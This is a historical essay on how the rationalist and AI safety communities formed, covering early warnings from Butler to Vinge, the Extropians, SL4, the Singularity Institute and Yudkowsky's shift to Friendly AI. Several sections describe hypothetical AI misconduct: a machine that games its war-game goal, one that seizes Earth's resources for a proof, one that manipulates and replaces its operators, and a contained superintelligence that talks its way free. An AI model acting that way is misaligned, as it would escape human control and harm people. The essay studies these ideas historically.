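# Origins and history of the rationalist and AI safety communities

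## Who the rationalists and the AI safety community are

The rationalist community is a movement of people who try to improve their own reasoning and found one another through the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. The artificial intelligence (AI) safety community consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who try to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Both took shape after 2000, partly on the same websites and later around the San Francisco Bay Area, and many of the first people to work on AI safety were rationalists. Each community now has many members who have little to do with the other.

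### The rationalist community

The stated purpose of LessWrong, a forum that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, is to improve human reasoning and decision-making. Members usually call people rational to the degree that their reasoning leads to accurate beliefs and, through those beliefs, to decisions that serve their goals. They call accuracy of belief "epistemic rationality" and success in reaching goals "instrumental rationality". They draw on psychologists' work on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement, and on probability theory, especially Bayesian inference, a rule for adjusting one's confidence in a claim in response to evidence. Much of their shared vocabulary comes from the Sequences, essays that Yudkowsky wrote from 2006 to 2009. This use of "rationality" is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes.

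The community has no membership list, and its members disagree about who belongs. People who have moved away from its typical views often call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "post-rationalist". Some rationalists share houses in Berkeley and socialize mostly with each other, but most do not. In LessWrong's 2023 user survey, 60% of respondents did not attend the forum's meetups at all.

### AI safety and its terms

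"AI safety" has a wide and a narrow meaning. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the wide one, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI systems. Work on biased algorithms or privacy then counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many people in the field would accept this definition if asked, but in practice reserve the term for work on catastrophic harm from future systems. They want the field to adopt the wide meaning because the boundary of a discipline affects whom politicians and the public consult as experts. The narrow meaning works better for a history because it picks out people who share founders, forums and funders, whereas the wide one includes thousands of researchers who never had any dealings with each other.

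In the narrow sense, AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The worst such harms would be human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and the risk of either is called existential risk. The community fears that superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, could cause such harm even without any ill will. The glossary in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a critical guide from the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, defines superintelligence similarly but warns readers against treating it as inevitable.

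Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Some writers ask for more, as when Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* refers to AI that acts in accordance with human values. The two goals can conflict, since a system that does what a malicious user intends violates most people's values. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field took formal shape in the mid-2010s with alignment as its first concern, and later added research on governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in answer to critics.

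AI ethics, a neighbouring field, studies the harms AI systems already do, such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions, and whose interests the systems serve, while AI safety has mostly studied whether people could control much stronger systems later. The two fields have often been on bad terms. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), many ethics researchers were outraged when safety advocates circulated public letters about superintelligence in 2023, and complained that the fixation on the long term was short-sighted.

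In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety and ethics. They found that 83% of co-author links joined people in the same camp. Individual careers look less divided, since just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used both safety and ethics keywords.

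### Transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism

Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, is older than either community. Several people who later became rationalists first discussed superintelligence on transhumanist mailing lists. One of these lists, SL4, began in February 2000 and covered transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, an online chronology that Issa Rice started.

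Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. It started with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and existential risk from AI later became one of its main concerns. According to Transformer, effective altruists do a small part of the world's work on global health or animal welfare but dominate the AI safety ecosystem, partly because they took up the subject so early.

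Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, helps to explain that interest. If the future could hold far more people than are alive today, a small cut in the probability of extinction might do more good than a large benefit now. AlgorithmWatch describes a stronger version, in which effects on the far future should dominate decisions, so that lowering the chance of extinction outweighs building a hospital. Many people who accept the milder view would reject the stronger one. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade has reason to worry about it without being a longtermist.

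The rationalist and effective altruist communities overlap substantially but not completely. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, 28% of respondents called themselves effective altruists, 35% chose "sorta" and 37% said no. Among effective altruists surveyed, the share who had first heard of their movement through LessWrong fell from 31% in 2014 to 8% in 2020.

Outsiders often use a single name for the rationalists, the AI safety community and the movements around them. The blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, calls the rationalist community "the EA formation". The American journalist Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, shortens effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism to "ERL". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven ideologies, including transhumanism, under the acronym TESCREAL.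 Such labels reflect real ties of friendship and money, but they also make it easy to accuse people of beliefs they don't hold.

### Why the two communities are not the same

Most rationalists do not work on AI. About 16% of the respondents to the 2023 survey who gave a profession worked in AI or studied it, including both people who build AI systems and people who try to make them safe. More than twice as many had other practical computing jobs.

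AI safety gained a second source of recruits in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an AI safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. That year Dario Amodei and colleagues also published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out technical problems that machine-learning researchers could work on without first accepting any philosophy about superintelligence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Vael Gates, who interviewed about a hundred AI experts in 2022, concluded that they preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical material. The 2025 survey also found that many experts who were highly skilled in machine learning knew little about AI safety.

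Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 people whose conference papers matched safety keywords and no ethics keywords, about three times as many people as ever answered a LessWrong survey. The count is a rough guide to scale, because the keywords are broad and many of these researchers may not think of themselves as part of any safety community.

Until recently, most academics dismissed the study of existential risk from AI as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended an event of the safety non-profit FAR.AI in October 2026, attributes academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. It describes academics as still a little more reluctant to speculate than others, but adds that AI can already do so much that the subject no longer requires much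 speculation.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* draws the boundary differently, treating the overlapping groups as one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It bases this on a study of web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Effective altruists and rationalists gather in several of those places, so the method is good at finding people who belong to more than one group. Roytburg and Miller, by contrast, left out papers that had not appeared at a conference, which excluded much of the research that safety researchers publish only online.

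There is little evidence on how many safety researchers have never read LessWrong. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen believes that people in the field read Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano less than they used to, but he gives no count. The connection to rationalist writing is clearer among senior researchers. According to Transformer, many of the most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to enter the field.

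### Chronology

The dates of the 2000, 2006 and 2009 entries come from the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The date of the last entry comes from an essay by the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Max More and Tom Bell publish the first issue of *Extropy*, the magazine of a transhumanist group, the Extropians |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and his backers incorporate the Singularity Institute, from 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
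| November 2006 | Robin Hanson starts Overcoming Bias, with Yudkowsky as a main contributor |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found the AI company DeepMind in London |
| 2011 | Effective altruism gets its name |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launch OpenAI |
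| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| 2021 | Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major funder of EA, goes bankrupt |
| 2023 | Thousands of people sign public letters that ask for a pause in AI development or rank its risks with pandemics and nuclear war |
| 8 September 2026 | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction |

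### People

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute and LessWrong.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, wrote *Superintelligence*.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, started Overcoming Bias and debated Yudkowsky there in 2008 on how suddenly AI would advance.
- Anna Salamon helped to found the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques.
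- Nate Soares took over the running of MIRI in 2015.
- Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under that pen name, started Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021.
- Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at a US government centre for AI standards.
- Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, a large EA-linked grantmaker that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving.
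- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is a long-standing donor to AI safety organisations.
- Peter Thiel, a technology investor, gave the Singularity Institute some of its early money.
- Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, heads Anthropic.

### Kinds of evidence and their biases

Much of this history comes from people's recollections. Participants and close observers know things that no document records, but they write with hindsight and about friends. Rao, for example, counts several deep insiders as friends, and his own blog began at about the same time as Overcoming Bias and shared many of its readers. He used to find the community easy to ignore and now writes against it because he thinks it has become too consequential. His account is better evidence of how the rationalists looked from close by than of events he did not witness.

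Archives are more reliable than memory for dates, but their coverage depends on which entries someone chose to include. The *Timeline of the rationality community* lists many launches, blog posts, grants and bans, all of which leave dated web pages. Its entries stop in 2017, and its own list of gaps includes the growth of shared houses and local meetups and an early ban on discussing the Singularity Institute's work on LessWrong. Even simple dates can be uncertain. The timeline lists a test version of LessWrong as going live on 26 February 2009, while other accounts put the launch on 1 February.

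Surveys include ordinary members who never write memoirs, but only those who choose to answer. LessWrong's survey drew 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. Swings of that size are little help in estimating how many members there were, and in 2023 the organiser saw responses rise each time someone advertised the survey in a new place. Keen members probably answer more often than casual ones. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, an analysis of a survey of effective altruists, raises the same problem of people who do not respond.

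Critics report facts that members would prefer to leave out, and many of these critics have a cause. Duncan sets out to show that the community bred abuse, "race science" and a fondness for autocracy. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness, follows Gebru and Torres in tracing AI safety to a second wave of eugenics. Both select facts to fit a charge, so the facts need to be checked one by one rather than discarded. Sympathetic writers have stakes too. Transformer criticises the field's dependence on a few EA-linked donors, and discloses that the largest of them is its own main funder. Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, considers the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism largely absurd, but warns his readers that their absurdity would not show AI to be safe.

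## Early texts: warnings before there was a community, 1863 to 1993

Predictions that machines would take control from people appeared more than a century before anyone founded an organisation to prevent it. The best-known writers to make them were Samuel Butler, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge. They did not all fear the same thing, and one or two may not have been afraid. Wiener came closest to the argument that AI safety researchers make now.

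### Butler and Turing

The English writer Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived there. His letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life. He argued that machines survive by being useful to humans, much as animals survive by natural selection, so people have every reason to keep improving them, and machines advance much faster than animals. He thought that self-regulating devices would in time do for machines what intellect had done for humans, and that humans would then be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans.

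Butler expected the machines to have no evil passions and to look after people well, because they would need people to repair them and build new ones. He admitted that machines might one day reproduce without help, though he found this hard to imagine. He ended the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if people could not do this, they were already slaves. He was joking at least part of the time (he mentioned "a fertile union between two steam engines"). He predicted that humans would lose their supremacy, not that they would die out.

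Turing, the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, took up Butler's idea in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He argued that if intelligent machines were possible, they would probably soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect the machines at some stage "to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a broadcast that year, he said that people would feel greatly humbled even if they kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

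Scholars disagree about how seriously to take this. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads the lecture as utopian satire, aimed at intellectuals who would lose their privileges once machines could do their work. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called its vision of the future "comic-strip stuff". Gonçalves is persuasive about the target, because the same passage makes fun of intellectuals who fear for their jobs. But Turing could still have meant the forecast, and Gonçalves thinks he did believe such machines were possible. The lecture is incomplete as a warning, because Turing doesn't say what harm the machines would do once they were in control.

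### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) began by attacking the belief that a machine can do only what its maker put into it and therefore always stays under control. His evidence came from checkers programs that gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and changed the weights after comparing games they had won with games they had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat its programmer. People could in principle work out why it played as it did, but not necessarily in time to act.

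Time matters because people control machines by feedback, watching what a machine does and correcting it. If the machine works much faster than they can, it may finish before they understand what it is doing. An off switch is then little help, because they do not know when to press it. Wiener compared people in this position to a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

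Meanwhile the machine goes on pursuing the purpose its programmers gave it. Wiener imagined a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might choose a move that counted as a win under the rules but destroyed the country. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

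This argument holds even if the machine has no ill will and is no cleverer than people in general. Wiener expected the human brain to remain superior at some level for a long time. The argument does depend on people being unable to step in before the damage is done, and not all of his examples meet that condition. In one, a bottle factory set to maximize productivity bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles, but only because the owner fails to notice for six months. The war machine is a better example, since nobody can reverse a nuclear strike.

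### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a reply in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extract reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of a machine that someone has not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He says that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion.

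Samuel's reply is a good answer to the claim that machines develop wills of their own, but Wiener's argument did not depend on that claim. His bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to. The danger lies in the "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer can specify a goal and a method of learning and still not foresee what the machine will derive from them. Samuel himself did not choose the weights with which his program came to beat him. His reply is even weaker against today's AI systems, whose developers choose the data and the training procedure but write almost none of the rules that the systems end up following. Samuel could fairly say that in each of Wiener's cases the fault lies with a person who asked for the wrong thing, but Wiener could have agreed without giving up any of his argument.

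Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opens by calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In drafts of a comment on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later attitude as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified, but admitted that computers had become far better at handling information than Wiener had expected. Wiener had given no date for a disaster, so twenty years without one did not refute him, and the computers of 1981 learned little and controlled little that people could not stop.

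### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which AI improves AI at a growing pace. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
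2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, until human intelligence was left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

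Gizmodo points out that later writers almost always omit the condition in step 5 and the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wanted the machine built but also worried about it. His condition is also strange, because a machine's advice on how to control it is useful only if the machine is already honest and cooperative.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a machine that can out-design every human may not be able to design something better than itself. Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key issue is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the one before, then after 50 generations the machines are about 117 times as capable as the first. But if improvements become harder to find, so that the first redesign adds 50%, the second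 25%, the third 12.5% and so on, the machines never become 2.4 times as capable as the first. Good's premises are compatible with both cases. They also leave open how long each generation takes, and a machine that had to build factories or wait for experiments might need decades.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good wrote, and that humans conceived every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. His evidence ends in November 2025 and comes from machines far weaker than the one Good imagined, so it cannot settle step 4, which concerns a machine that surpasses everyone at everything.

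Good had already written in 1959 that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The quotation appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) by Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote as lukeprog and was director of the Singularity Institute at the time. By 1970 Good no longer thought people could rely on switching a machine off. He wrote that a machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots, so people would have to watch its "motivation" as they do with politicians.

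### Minsky's example

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested a case that combines Wiener's worry with Good's machine. Someone asks a very capable program to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and the program takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. The request is harmless, and the program takes the resources only because they would help with the proof, a pattern that later theorists called instrumental convergence. The example is known mostly from other people's retellings, and its date is uncertain.

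In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Claude did not take over any resources and nothing else went wrong, so the proof does not support Minsky's warning. It does not refute the warning either, because Minsky's program could seize the Earth's resources and needed them for its proof. Claude did not need them, and Alpöge said he guided the approach until near the end, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

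### Vinge and the singularity

In a 1993 essay, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its most popular name, the singularity. The essay, reproduced in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes Good and a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of technology approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge himself considered the creation of superhuman intelligence essential, and he expected it within thirty years.

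In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find three mechanisms in Vinge's essay: accelerating technical progress, Good's intelligence explosion, and competition, because whoever builds superhuman intelligence first stands to gain so much that nobody will hold back. They object that believing in inevitability itself pressures people to race. The competition argument was new for Vinge, but according to lukeprog, a writer named Cade had already argued in 1966 that nations would have to hand over control to machines or submit to nations that had done so.

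Vinge also argued that people could not keep a superintelligence contained. He thought a mind a million times faster than the people confining it would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Wiener had also pointed to a gap in speed, but unlike Vinge's superintelligence, his machines do harm without wanting to escape.

### Why no field formed

*Fortune* publicized the fear of man-made devices destroying their makers in *Will the computer outwit man?*, where Burck (1964) wrote that this fear had always haunted the human race. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

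In June 1972, ten men, nearly all of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to consider the social implications of their work. Powell (2023) reconstructed the conference from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh, put Good's 1965 paper on the reading list and surveyed participants on whether the risk of an ultimate "take-over" by machines was significant. They discussed losing control of systems too complex to understand, machines that would help "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. They signed a cautious statement that committed nobody to further work. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, said it was "too early to speculate".

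Powell calls this excuse disingenuous, because the group speculated freely and postponed only the action. She attributes the delay to threats to the researchers' funding and to their political views about the future. Both probably mattered, but the excuse had some merit. In 1960 chess programs played like a fair amateur, and a researcher in 1972 who wanted to test a safeguard against superintelligence had nothing to test it on. By contrast, scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* within months of Hiroshima, when everyone could see what the bomb did. The people who warned about AI also had other careers, and no donor was paying anyone to work on the problem.

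In *X-Risk* (2020), a history of the idea of human extinction, the historian Thomas Moynihan argues that until the Enlightenment few people could conceive of extinction as a permanent loss. Many assumed that nature would bring back whatever had vanished, or that other worlds were full of beings like us. Religious prophecies also gave the end of the world a meaning that extinction does not have. His argument helps explain why warnings like Butler's are no older than the nineteenth century. It explains less well why almost nobody organised around AI in the decades after 1945, when nuclear weapons had made extinction easy to imagine.

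### Who compiled the list of forerunners

People already in the community compiled most of the familiar list of forerunners. lukeprog assembled an influential version for LessWrong in 2012, partly to reduce "unwarranted hero worship" by showing how many people had contributed. When another member asked whether the exercise was worth the time, he replied that he had hoped to find a good idea he did not already know, but had not found one.

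lukeprog's choices have shaped how readers see the early texts. He files Butler's letter under existential risk, although Butler expected humanity to survive and even improve under the machines. He quotes Turing on machines taking control but cuts the jokes about intellectuals and the reference to *Erewhon*. He omits Wiener altogether. A separate LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, describes a striking overlap between the 1960 article and the forum's own discussions, which suggests that at least some members reached the argument without him. Writing in another field, the philosopher Bynum presents Wiener in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* as a pioneer in thinking about the social and ethical effects of computers.

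Fisher and Severini call the story that begins with von Neumann "Singularitarian lore". They point to Henry Adams, an American historian whom most accounts overlook. In 1904, Adams derived a law of accelerating progress from the growth of coal extraction, and he later predicted that the curve would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Some of these writers referred to earlier ones. Turing and Wiener both mentioned Butler. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) begins with Turing's article on whether a computer could think, and Vinge quoted Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Singularity Institute's statement of purpose by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with Good's 1965 argument. Lukeprog's 2012 timeline stops at 1993. By then the Extropians' mailing list was two years old and new ideas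 were appearing too fast to list.

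## Mailing lists, blogs and memoirs: how the rationalist community formed, 1988 to 2016

The Extropians coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder. They wanted to use technology to live indefinitely, improve their own minds and settle space, and many of them distrusted governments. The archive of their email list holds about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026). The list's members included Bostrom, Hanson, Minsky and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks.

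### The case for building superintelligence quickly

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list on 18 November 1996. He wrote in the announcement that the "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible (Yudkowsky, 1996). In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading one sentence in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. One list member objected in December 1996 that intelligence might level off at some universal limit. Yudkowsky answered that he had a technical definition of smartness, but a definition cannot show that there is no limit.

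He soon had an argument for his haste. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several autobiographical essays from 2008 that the website Read the Sequences reprints:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so this possibility makes no difference to any choice.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they do not know what it is.
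4. Philosophers have failed to find it for 2,500 years, so the problem probably needs a superintelligence.
5. A superintelligence that worked out what is right would do it.
6. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do, and anyone who says it would wipe out humanity must mean that this would be right or that nothing is.

The arithmetic in the second step is correct. If *p* is the probability that life has a meaning, the expected gain from building a superintelligence is *p* times the gain if it has one, plus (1 − *p*) times zero. But the zero is correct only if nothing matters to anyone when life has no objective meaning, and people would still mind dying. The fifth step is worse, because it relies on an assumption that Yudkowsky later wrote he had made without noticing, that any mind which worked out what it should do would necessarily do it.

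Bostrom had challenged that assumption on the Extropians list in December 1998. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a mind may recognise what is good without caring about it. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought people would get the values wrong and the machine would amplify their errors. If it defined "human" too rigidly, for example, it might keep people alive for ever and forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve boredom. He wanted the AI to look for correct answers instead, and thought it would be immoral to make sure it was kind to humans.

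Yudkowsky later accepted Bostrom's point, but he still worried that people would specify values badly. That worry is now one of the standard reasons for thinking alignment is difficult. In 1998 he had mistakenly supposed that leaving the values out would avoid the problem.

A few months later Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity. He passed on complaints that the Extropians rarely discussed what to do now and had no resources to do it with. His list would be open to "any random millionaire" who might be interested, but would exclude all but brief remarks on ethics and any debate about whether a future was desirable in principle.

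### SL4 and the trouble with dates

Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, lasted longer. He ranked ideas about the future by how startling people found them, and SL4 was short for "Shock Level Four", the top level, which included superintelligence.

The history page on LessWrong dates the start of SL4 and its chat channel to "around 2001", but the *Timeline of the rationality community* puts the first email on 6 February 2000. Surviving messages confirm the earlier year, since on 2 April 2000 Greg A (2000) replied to a message that another member had sent to SL4 on 12 March. The chat channel came later. Yudkowsky (2002) announced the list's first chat on 8 February 2002. The writer of the LessWrong page may have remembered the two events as one and chosen a year between them.

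The message of 12 March forwarded a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who feared that self-replicating technologies might cause "something like extinction" within two generations. SL4's members were already reading about extinction five weeks after the list began, before the Singularity Institute existed.

Even documents from the time contain errors. Yudkowsky's email about the 1999 list gave its launch date as 11 April, but the web page he copied into the same email said "Sunday, March 11th". In 1999, 11 March was a Thursday and 11 April was a Sunday. The wrong date still appears in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the website Timelines.

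### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky had proposed such an institution in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). According to his essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wanted superintelligence of any kind to be built, by any method that looked as if it might work. He preferred trying all the methods at once, in an open-source project like the Manhattan Project.

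According to Timelines, the institute gave its purpose on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This slightly complicates the usual story that the founders set up the institute to build AI quickly and later converted it to safety. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that would reliably benefit people and not harm them. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he traced his interest in it to a small doubt in 2000, when it occurred to him that people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would surely prefer not to die, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences. He began to work out a morality for the AI to fall back on.

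Messages from that autumn support this account. In September Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he trusted scientists' good intentions but was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever would build the first AI, though he still opposed any coercion to control them. By October he was discussing Friendly AI on SL4 with the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel. Goertzel expected AI to become more intelligent slowly, within a human economy, while Yudkowsky expected a very rapid rise and argued that designing for one made sense in any case.

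The institute published the results on 15 June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length document (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such safeguards would fail as the AI improved. He also assumed, to be cautious, that nobody could restrain it by force. A perfect Friendly AI, as he described it, would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was. It could recognise a better philosophy than theirs and redesign itself to match.

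Yudkowsky considered Minsky's example of the machine that takes over the solar system to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He replied that the story shocks people because everyone in the audience knows the machine's behaviour is unfriendly. If designers could build an AI that fully understood the judgements behind that reaction, they might not need to compromise. This reply is incomplete because, as Bostrom had argued in 1998, a machine could understand those judgements perfectly well and not act on them. Yudkowsky did address motivation, since much of the document concerns the design of goals, but he was still optimistic about it. In his chapter on policy, he marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology) with minus signs and selective support for some projects with a plus.

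### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 2001 Yudkowsky still intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He had allowed for the possibility that he was wrong without changing his plans much. He later regretted this, and wrote that he had avoided admitting one large mistake by making a series of small concessions.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky traces the break to an unfinished science-fiction story. In 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites. A reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that his designs for AI looked rather like his description of the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien design would be too hard for people to build. Then, for his story, he invented a physical device that forced a particular outcome without thinking or evolving. Human intelligence,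 natural selection and the device all steered events, and he called each an "optimization process", meaning a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

This idea undermined his old view because it describes intelligence without assuming anything about wisdom or conscience. An AI of this kind has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a utility function, a rule that scores the outcomes. It picks the actions that lead to high scores. With a different function, it would pursue other outcomes just as skilfully, and no step in the process checks whether the function is a good one. Yudkowsky reconsidered his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything in reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

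In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that as a result he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code, which lowered his standing among people who judged AI projects by their code. He had known in theory that he might be wrong, but he had never felt that a mistake could kill everyone, even if his intentions were good and his arguments sensible.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a cautious project would probably come second. Another commenter replied that there was no point in being first to build a machine that killed everyone. That is true, but it gives a cautious project no way to stop a careless one. A third commenter complained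 that Yudkowsky's position was never tested, which was fair in 2008, when nobody had an AI capable enough to test it on.

These essays are the fullest account of the change, but they have clear weaknesses as evidence. The last is dated 30 September 2008, about six years after the events (GreaterWrong, 2008). Yudkowsky admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he could not bear to reread his old writing. He put the break in late 2002, but the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* gives 2003. He was also telling the story to teach a lesson, which gave him a reason to draw a sharp contrast between folly and insight.

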